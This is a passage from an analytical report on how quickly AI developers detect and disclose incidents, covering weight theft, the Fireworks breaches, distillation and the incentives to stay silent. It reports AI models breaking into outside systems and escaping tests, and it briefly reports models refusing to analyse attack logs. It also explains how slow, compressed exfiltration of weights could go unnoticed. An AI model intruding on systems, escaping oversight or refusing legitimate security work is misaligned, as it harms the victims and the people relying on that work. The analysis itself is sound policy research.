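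The companies also mostly had no clear legal duty to report. Fischer and Presta write that no such incident had clearly met SB 53's definition. The reporting delays therefore show how quickly developers chose to report under intense public attention. They may have reported sooner than usual because of that attention, or because admitting these incidents carried relatively little legal risk. Most of the incidents exposed no personal data, and the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when a model acts on its own.

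The EU is a partial exception. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice and reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, although Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act required it to. Non-binding European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. If the Medicare break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI's first report to the AI Office was due by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company emailed Services Australia.

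## What is known about stolen or compromised AI models

By 5 December 2026, no leading AI developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest cases are leaks by people who had permission to hold the weights, thefts of other secrets from OpenAI and Google, and a break-in at a smaller company, Fireworks AI, that exposed unfinished weights belonging to a few customers.

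This silence is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A developer may have missed one, and the US state AI laws would not require it to report a theft that had hurt nobody. Outsiders can't check either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information. It describes four levels of assurance that an audit could give, and current practice reaches the first at best. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible. An auditor today could review how a developer protects its weights but could not rule out that it was hiding a theft.

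| | What got out | Detection delay | Publication delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Details of its technology | Unknown | About 15 months from the date OpenAI told its staff | *The New York Times* |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Designs for AI chips and software | About 19 months from the first upload | About 10 weeks | US prosecutors |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Days at most | None; the leak was public | The leaker |
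| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete weights | Unknown for the first intrusion; same day for the second | 16 or 34 days for the weights | Fireworks |

### Secrets taken from OpenAI and Google

In early 2023 a hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, *The New York Times* reported in July 2024. According to its sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

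OpenAI's reason for not telling the public is consistent with breach notification laws, which cover only personal data. Its reason for not telling the FBI is weaker, because if the executives were wrong about who the hacker was, nobody outside the company could have corrected them.

In the Google case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at the company, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. According to prosecutors, he avoided detection by pasting the contents into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its models, but did not include the models' weights.

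In early December 2023 Google noticed a later batch of uploads and questioned Ding, who signed a statement saying he had deleted the files but did not mention his earlier uploads. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier uploads at the end of the month. The evidence had been in Google's records for up to 19 months.

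The FBI searched Ding's home in early January 2024, and prosecutors announced the charges on 6 March. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

### Leaked weights and unauthorised use

Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous web forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already made too many copies for the requests to work. Early in 2024 an anonymous user published a compressed copy of a model from Mistral, a French developer. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. These are probably the one or two leaks that RAND counted in 2024.

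Both leaks became known quickly because the leakers wanted other people to have the models, so these cases are a poor guide to how long a copy stolen by a spy would stay secret.

People can also use a restricted model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had used a contractor's systems to access Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes a separate exposure, in which an unreleased flagship model briefly appeared in a user interface and developers tried it before access disappeared. Both count as model compromise, but the developer can end such access by closing an account or changing a setting.

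### The Fireworks breaches of October 2026

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Most are open models, whose original weights anyone can download, but customers can also train their own versions. Intruders broke in twice in October 2026. The dates below come mainly from *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) and from a timeline in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), published by Notion, a workspace software company and Fireworks customer.

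| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds that someone is misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | The intruder uses Fireworks' credentials to reach data belonging to Uber |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts the connection |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached a small set of data, which turns out to be artificial test data |
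| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which Notion data the breach affected |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes a fuller account, and Notion contacts affected customers |
| 10 November | Uber files breach notices with state attorneys general |

Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October, according to the DoNews article *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). DoNews is a Chinese news site. In the bulletin, Fireworks said that the intruder had reached passwords and access keys that some customers had stored with it, but that there was no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. In its update of 9 November, Fireworks said that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and "incomplete" model weights.

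News reports disagree about which intrusion exposed the weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributes the exposure to the first, while KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) attributes it to the second. If Bloomberg is right, the first bulletin missed an important part of the breach, and the public learned of it 34 days after Fireworks discovered the intrusion. If KIberblick is right, the delay was 16 days, and the first bulletin may have been accurate when Fireworks wrote it. In either case, the public timeline doesn't show when Fireworks learned that the weights were involved, so the delay in reporting their exposure is uncertain.

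It is also unclear how valuable the weights were to the intruder. "Incomplete" could describe a partly trained model, which might still run, or a file with pieces missing, which might not. 杨's wording, "unfinished", fits the first meaning better. Since Fireworks mostly serves open models, the weights were probably customers' adapted versions of models that were already public. Their theft could hurt those customers, but it is very different from the theft of a frontier model.

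Fireworks told law enforcement and the affected customers, according to Claims Journal. It notified Uber within three days. It notified Notion nine days after the second intrusion, but that first message was only about test data, and Fireworks took another six days to confirm the full extent.

Fireworks may have been slow to answer partly because it was storing data it had promised not to keep. KIberblick reports that Fireworks' contract with Notion ruled out retaining any data, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had retained some. A company that doesn't know what data it holds will take longer to work out what an intruder could have taken.

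The delay mattered because intruders could use what they found at one company to attack another. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. According to David, some of those records contained working credentials, and someone used them to tamper with an extension that Cursor's marketplace then served for about 11 hours on 29 October. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion led to the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

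Fireworks was one of many victims that month. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, listed nine such companies that disclosed incidents in October and added three more in early November. One of the additions was Brev, owned by the chip company Nvidia, where unauthorised activity lasted from 4 to 20 October. The attackers mostly wanted to resell access to AI models at the victims' expense, a crime known as LLMjacking. They need a customer's access keys for this, not the model weights, so the incidents are better evidence of weak security at AI companies than of an interest in stealing models.

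### Distillation

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through a technique called distillation. A company sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Just Security describes distillation as well established and often legitimate. A developer may use it to make a smaller and cheaper version of its own model. It becomes adversarial when a rival uses fake accounts and evades the developer's defences to collect the answers.

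During distillation, the teacher's weights stay on the developer's computers, which send back only the model's output, usually text. Training gives the student its own, different weights, and it may have far fewer of them. The rival's model behaves like the teacher on the kinds of questions the rival asked, but perhaps not on others. Someone who stole the weights would have everything the model can do, including abilities that the developer's safeguards normally block. Just Security adds that outsiders can't easily measure how much a rival gained from a particular distillation campaign.

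In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based companies had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation that month against seven China-based labs, which it said had used proxy networks, fake accounts and conversations harvested from users. Both figures count accused organizations rather than stolen models, although the word "attack" can suggest otherwise.

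OpenAI and Google have also complained about the practice. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* quotes Google as saying that "commercially motivated" actors had prompted Gemini thousands of times to improve their own models.

Security flaws can make distillation cheaper. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security company Xint found a way to move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers, from one OpenAI model to another. These traces could be more useful for training a student model than the answers alone. But they are still output, so a rival that exploited this flaw would not have the weights.

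Distillation leaves much better evidence than the theft of weights does. Every question passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can look for thousands of similar questions from linked accounts. Developers also have less reason to hide distillation, because they can blame a rival for it, whereas announcing a theft means admitting that their own security failed. Their willingness to talk about distillation is therefore weak evidence of how promptly they would disclose a theft.

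### How well AI companies protect their models

RAND's 2024 report identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold model weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. It also defined five levels of security, the highest of which would stop most operations by the most capable states. RAND thought developers would need years more work to reach that level.

Researchers have shown that companies hosting other people's models were vulnerable. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes a year-long project in which staff at the security company Wiz tested Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and gained access to confidential data and models. The researchers intended to report what they found, which a criminal using the same methods would not have done.

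A later Wiz analysis, described in *AI Cyberattacks*, found that 65% of the companies on Forbes' list of 50 leading AI businesses had leaked secrets such as access keys on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wiz says such credentials could let an intruder extract proprietary models or tamper with training. Wiz sells protection against such leaks, and the figure doesn't show that anyone used the keys. It also covers many companies that don't train frontier models, so it may be a poor measure of security at the largest developers.

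Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine each developer's information security as a whole, including models it uses only internally. That would help protect the most valuable targets, since a developer's best model may be unreleased. They also want new reviews after serious incidents, because an audit can go out of date within weeks.

### Why a theft of weights may go unnoticed

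Employees who work with model weights can steal them most easily. Engineers load, move and test models for their jobs, so an extra copy may look like ordinary work. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, even though Ding was sending files from a company laptop to a personal account. That delay was more than twice the average for detecting insider misuse in the breach letters Bisogni studied.

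An outsider with stolen credentials can look just like an insider. David reports that Uber's alerts did not go off in October because the intruder used credentials Uber had issued to its vendor. A monitoring system that checks only whether a user has permission will miss theft by insiders and by outsiders using stolen credentials.

Copying a model also leaves the original in place. An employee will usually notice a missing laptop the same day, but a model that has been copied runs exactly as before, so customers see no difference.

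The size of the weights gives developers some protection, but an intruder can compress them or copy them slowly. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Compressing each weight to half a byte loses some quality but leaves only 500 gigabytes to move. This takes about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about 46 days at 1 megabit per second, roughly the rate of a video call. The slower transfer is easier to hide in normal traffic but gives the security team more than six weeks to find it. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would have to copy them slowly.

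Victims of many other crimes find out afterwards, even if nobody notices the transfer when it happens. A person whose card number is stolen sees a strange charge. A victim of LLMjacking gets a bill, which could exceed $100,000 for a single day in cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. But if a thief runs stolen weights on their own computers, the developer's accounts show no added cost, and customers have no losses to complain about.

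The developer might still recognise its model if the thief offered it to the public. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy. But a watermark doesn't help if the thief uses the model only in private. Resemblance is weaker evidence, because a model trained by distillation can also answer much like the original. A similar rival product therefore isn't enough on its own to show that anyone copied the weights.

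## How far the breach record predicts AI developers' delays

The breach record suggests that an AI developer that knows about an incident and must report it will take weeks to do so. The record is much less useful for predicting how long the theft of a model would go unnoticed, and it gives almost no indication of when the public would learn of a theft that the developer could legally keep secret.

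The comparison is useful because the company faces much the same choice. Whether an intruder takes customer records or model weights, the company usually learns of it before any regulator does, expects disclosure to be expensive, and decides for itself whether the law requires a report. The circumstances differ:

| | Theft of personal data | Theft of model weights | Model-caused incident |
|---|---|---|---|
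| Who can act on a warning | The people in the database | Governments and other developers | The organisation the model entered |
| How outsiders may find out | Fraud, or data for sale | A public leak or an informant | The victim's own logs |
| Who could have one | Nearly any company | A few developers and their suppliers | Mostly developers and their testers |
| When harm appears | When the thief uses or sells the data | When the thief uses the model, perhaps untraceably | Usually during the incident |
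| Who else may want silence | Police | Police, intelligence agencies and defence customers | The victim, until it has fixed the flaw |

### Detection

Theft of model weights would take far longer to detect than the breaches on record, for which the median detection delay was 3 days among BakerHostetler's clients and 20 days in the California notices. Those breaches come to light when ransomware gangs announce themselves or stolen customer data turns up for sale, whereas a thief who wants to run a model in private would keep the theft quiet.

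Cases where the culprit tried to hide are a better comparison. In the letters Bisogni read, organisations took an average of 250 days to detect insider misuse. Google took about 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. Both figures cover only cases that somebody eventually noticed, so the true average is probably longer.

Delays may be shorter for incidents caused by AI models than the breach record suggests. A developer that keeps transcripts of its tests has a fuller account of an intrusion than most hacked retailers, and it may also have better tools for analysing that account. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack logs in July, two Anthropic models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A developer can run its own models without such restrictions, so detection time would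 depend mostly on how often anyone reviews the transcripts.

### Reporting

The breach record is most useful for predicting reporting delays. The median delay was 44 days in the California notices and 59 days among BakerHostetler's clients in 2025, while AI developers told the victims of their models after 1, 3 and 29 days in the cases with known dates. Part of the gap may be time spent working out whom to notify. BakerHostetler's clients finished their technical investigations in a median of 23 days and presumably spent some of the remaining time on that step. A developer that reports stolen weights to a single government office can skip it, so three or four weeks is a better starting guess for its delay than six to eight.

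Close scrutiny may also shorten delays in disclosure. Amir and colleagues found that companies that withheld attacks had less coverage from financial analysts, weaker corporate governance and a lower risk of lawsuits than companies that disclosed them. Many people watch frontier developers, which makes them more like the companies that disclosed. But analysts can't see a developer's storage systems, and the researchers measured lawsuit risk only by whether a company belonged to a high-tech industry.

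The breach figures also come from companies that reported, mostly because a law required it. They don't show whether a company would report at all without a legal duty, and the law may not require a developer to report stolen weights.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, would escalate a theft of model weights before anyone had confirmed harm. They argue that there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. They tried their criteria on ten incidents, but none was a theft of weights, so they have argued for this use of the criteria without testing it.

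### Publication

A theft of model weights would not become public through letters to customers, so breach notices are little help in predicting public disclosure by developers. The nearest evidence comes from what listed companies tell investors. Amir and colleagues estimated that managers disclose an attack only once investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. This is a rough guide, because it is based on share-price movements after attacks between 2010 and 2015 and depends on a simple theory of how managers decide. But the pattern fits events in 2026, when the press revealed the break-ins by Meta's and Google's models before either company had published an account.

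### When hiding an incident pays

A simple model shows why a company might stay silent. Suppose that disclosing an incident now costs the company an amount D, which includes lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. If the company hides the incident, there is a probability p that someone finds out, in which case the company pays D plus a penalty F for hiding it. Otherwise, it pays nothing.

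The expected cost of hiding is therefore p × (D + F), and hiding is cheaper than disclosing when

p < D / (D + F).

For Yahoo, D can be set at $350 million, the amount Verizon took off the purchase price, and F at $35 million, the SEC's penalty. A company that cared only about money would then hide the incident unless it thought the chance of exposure was at least 350/385, or 91%. If F is instead $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty per violation, the threshold rises to 99.7%.

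This is an illustration, not an estimate for any AI developer. Verizon's discount reflected both the thefts and their late disclosure, and nobody knows what it would cost a developer to announce that someone had stolen its best model. SB 53's penalty for failing to report applies only to incidents the law makes reportable, so for a theft that has hurt nobody, the penalty is zero and the threshold is 100%.

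The table keeps D at $350 million and changes only the penalty.

| Penalty for hiding | F | Hiding is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 99.7% |
| The maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 | $10 million | 97% |
| The SEC's penalty against Yahoo | $35 million | 91% |
| Uber's settlement with the states | $148 million | 70% |
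| The SEC's penalty plus an invented $500 million for lost trust | $535 million | 40% |
| The EU's maximum for a developer with $20 billion in sales | $600 million | 37% |

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, records that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million as one of several concessions to opponents. By this arithmetic the cut made little difference, because both amounts are far smaller than D.

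Industry figures from 2012 suggest that the chance of exposure for ordinary companies was well below all these thresholds. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites these figures, in which only 3% to 30% of breaches became public. If they are right, a hidden breach had at most a 30% chance of coming out. But the figures are second-hand, and they probably include many small breaches that no journalist would pursue. A frontier developer would face a higher risk of exposure.

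### Audits

Laube and Böhme (2015), whom Bisogni cites for their doubts about penalties, derive the same formula in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*. In their model, p is the chance that a regulator audits the company. Without audits p is zero, so no fine is large enough to make a costly report worthwhile. If the fine equals the cost of disclosure, the regulator has to audit half of all companies in each period. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, so this would have meant over 40,000 audits.

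Conducting enough audits is much less of a problem for AI. If a law covered ten frontier developers, a regulator could audit all of them every year, and Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor annually from 2028. Detection is the harder problem. Brundage and colleagues' review of AI auditing suggests that current audits could easily miss a hidden theft, whereas Laube and Böhme assume that an audit uncovers every breach.

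An auditor who finds an unreported theft may not be able to tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme point out that higher fines therefore also hurt companies that didn't know about a theft. In their model, mandatory reporting benefits society most when a breach at one company endangers others, disclosure costs little, companies detect breaches reliably, and the authority passes on useful warnings. AI developers share suppliers, so an intruder may be able to move from one developer to another. But California doesn't require its officials to warn other developers about a reported theft.

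### Trust, personal liability and whistleblowers

Lost trust could be a much larger penalty than any fine. Amir and colleagues' share-price figures give a rough idea of its possible size. Companies that withheld an attack lost 3.56% of their value, compared with 0.72% for those that disclosed one. If the whole difference was punishment for hiding the attack, D is 0.72%, D + F is 3.56%, and the threshold is 20%. If the difference arose only because companies hid their worst attacks, investors imposed no penalty for hiding, and the threshold is 100%. Amir and colleagues favour the second explanation but allow that some of the fall may reflect lost reputation.

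The Medicare case also leaves it unclear how much lost trust harms a developer. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, disclosed the breach at the United Nations General Assembly, which gave it very wide publicity. But after OpenAI apologised the following week, he said the company had been very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

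The model also treats the company as a single person, but in practice a few managers decide. Suppose a security chief expects to lose $1 million in pay by disclosing a theft, and considers a criminal conviction for hiding it as bad as losing another $10 million. The chief's own threshold is 1/11, or 9%, even if the company's is 99%. Joe Sullivan's conviction over the Uber breach shows that this can happen. But personal liability can also discourage managers from asking questions.

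Whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure, and they raise it more when more people know about an incident. If ten employees know and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 40%. With fifty employees it is 92%, which is above the threshold for a penalty like the SEC's but below the one for SB 53. Real employees share managers and fears, so their decisions aren't independent, and the true chance could be much lower.

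Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must give employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents a way to raise concerns anonymously. The developer's officers and directors must see those concerns at least once a quarter, unless the complaint is about them. A rule like this might have helped at Yahoo, where nobody had adequately informed the full board. But according to the assembly committee's analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, and contractors run some of the tests in which models have escaped. Other employees keep their general right under California law to report violations, but a company may not be committing one if it stays silent about a theft that the law doesn't require it to report.

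### Confidential reports

A company has less reason to hide a theft if it only has to report it privately to a regulator. Suppose the report costs C in legal work and the regulator keeps it secret. An outsider might still expose the theft, and the company would then pay D whether or not it had told the regulator. Hiding the theft therefore saves C and adds only the risk of the penalty F, so hiding is cheaper on average when p is below C/F. If the legal work costs $100,000 and the penalty is $1 million, the threshold is 10%, compared with 99.7% for a public announcement.

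This result depends on the regulator keeping the report secret. If filing the report raised the chance of exposure by one percentage point, it would add $3.5 million to the expected cost. That is more than three times SB 53's maximum penalty, and the company would again be better off staying silent at almost any chance of exposure. A developer might reasonably worry about this, since California's officials may pass reports to other agencies.

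Regulators can also make reporting less risky or more rewarding. According to act legal, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should reduce the legal risk, but it won't stop customers from suing. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others. A developer that reported an intrusion could then learn whether the same intruder had attacked its rivals, which gives it a reason to report even if no fine is likely.

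### Why developers might report sooner

The best evidence that AI developers will disclose incidents faster than breached companies is that some already have, with little legal pressure. Anthropic tried to notify three organisations within three days of finding its models' break-ins and published an account three days later. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day and reported the incident to the EU's AI Office.

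Lawyers disagree about whether that last report was voluntary. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the incident to argue for better information-sharing requirements. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the EU's AI Act did require the incident to be reported, though the Act may not cover future incidents. If the Act did require it, OpenAI's report is evidence that a legal duty to report works, and weaker evidence of what developers do without one.

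Stock market listings could speed up disclosure too. The SEC's four-day rule already applies to Meta and to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and it would apply to any other developer that sold shares to the public in the US. Investors may also add pressure. In the model in *Damages and Materiality* (2024), managers receive private news at random times between compulsory reports, and the company's value falls further the longer they say nothing.

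That pressure works only if investors suspect that the company has something to disclose, and they may never have considered that a thief could have a copy of the model. Google kept three break-ins from the public for seven or eight weeks even though its parent, Alphabet, is publicly listed, presumably because the company didn't consider them material.

Developers also have close contacts with governments, some of which are their customers. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to layers of internal controls and audits. A developer that wants help against a foreign intruder has good reason to call the authorities, and these contacts make that easier, though they don't guarantee it. OpenAI's chief executive reportedly met Australia's acting prime minister in September 2026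 and didn't mention the Medicare breach.

### Why developers might report later

One reason to expect slower reports from AI developers is that the law requires less of them. Breach laws made companies disclose incidents they would have preferred to keep quiet, but the US state AI laws don't yet do this for a theft of weights that has injured nobody. According to the assembly committee's analysis, California lawmakers narrowed some types of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, again to meet opponents' concerns. The fines are small, and a federal contract may override SB 53. An intelligence agency could also ask a developer to say nothing while the agency watched the thief.

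The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this, since developers that sign it agree to report a theft of model weights within five days. Keeping reports confidential can also speed them up, because a developer that doesn't fear headlines has less reason to wait. Both points are convincing for reports to governments, but they give little reason to think the public would hear sooner.

There is therefore more reason to expect prompt disclosure when a model causes an incident, because the victim can use the warning and may discover the intrusion on its own. Delay is easier to expect when weights are stolen, and the 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal forum supports this, since the public didn't learn of it for 15 months.

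### What to expect in three situations

The ranges below are for a theft of model weights from a frontier developer. They are judgements based on a few cases, and they count from when the developer receives convincing evidence of the theft, even if the theft happened much earlier.

| Situation | Private report to a government | Public account | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider finds the theft | Days to six weeks | Days to six weeks; ten weeks or more if the authorities want silence | Moderate without a request for silence, low with one |
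| The developer finds it and no harm is visible | One day to 11 weeks, if it reports at all; most likely three or four weeks | More than two months, and perhaps never | Low |
| Nobody finds it | None | None | High that there will be no report; no basis for estimating how often this happens |

**When an outsider finds the theft**, the developer has little to gain from silence because someone else can reveal it. OpenAI named its models five days after Hugging Face published its account, Mistral confirmed its leak within days, and Yahoo announced the 2013 theft two to six weeks after police gave it the files. The forecast for this case deserves the most confidence because the delays were similar across very different incidents.

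The main exception is a discovery by police or an intelligence agency that wants to keep investigating. In the Ding case, prosecutors announced the charges about ten weeks after Google identified the earlier uploads. A developer might also dispute the evidence. If a rival's model merely resembled its own, the developer might need months to work out whether the rival had stolen the weights or used distillation.

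**If the developer finds the incident and no harm is visible**, the range for a private report runs from one day to 76 days. OpenAI notified Hugging Face in one day, while the slowest quarter of California's breach notices took at least 76. BakerHostetler's clients took roughly three or four weeks to investigate, and OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia. A developer that has signed the EU's Code should tell the AI Office within five days, but no public case shows whether developers meet that deadline when weights are stolen.

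Confidence is low because the range assumes that the developer decides to report. The FBI searched Ding's home within weeks of Google questioning him, so someone had evidently told the authorities quickly, but OpenAI didn't tell the FBI about the forum theft. One example each way is too little to estimate the chance of a report. Yahoo's 21 months of silence is also a poor basis for a forecast, because it exceeded the longest reporting delay in the California data.

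The expected delay would change if someone used the stolen model to hurt people and investigators traced the attack to the model. The state deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days would then apply, and the developer would have to explain when it first knew.

**If nobody finds the theft,** no deadline starts, and neither a larger fine nor a shorter deadline produces a report unless it also makes the developer look harder. Either change could increase or reduce the effort developers put into detection. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a second model, in which compulsory reporting can lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, though some enforcement practices may shift their priorities towards prevention. A regulator that punished developers only for thefts they knew about would give them a reason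 not to look. If it also required them to keep detailed logs of every transfer of weights and have an outsider review them, some of these thefts would be discovered.
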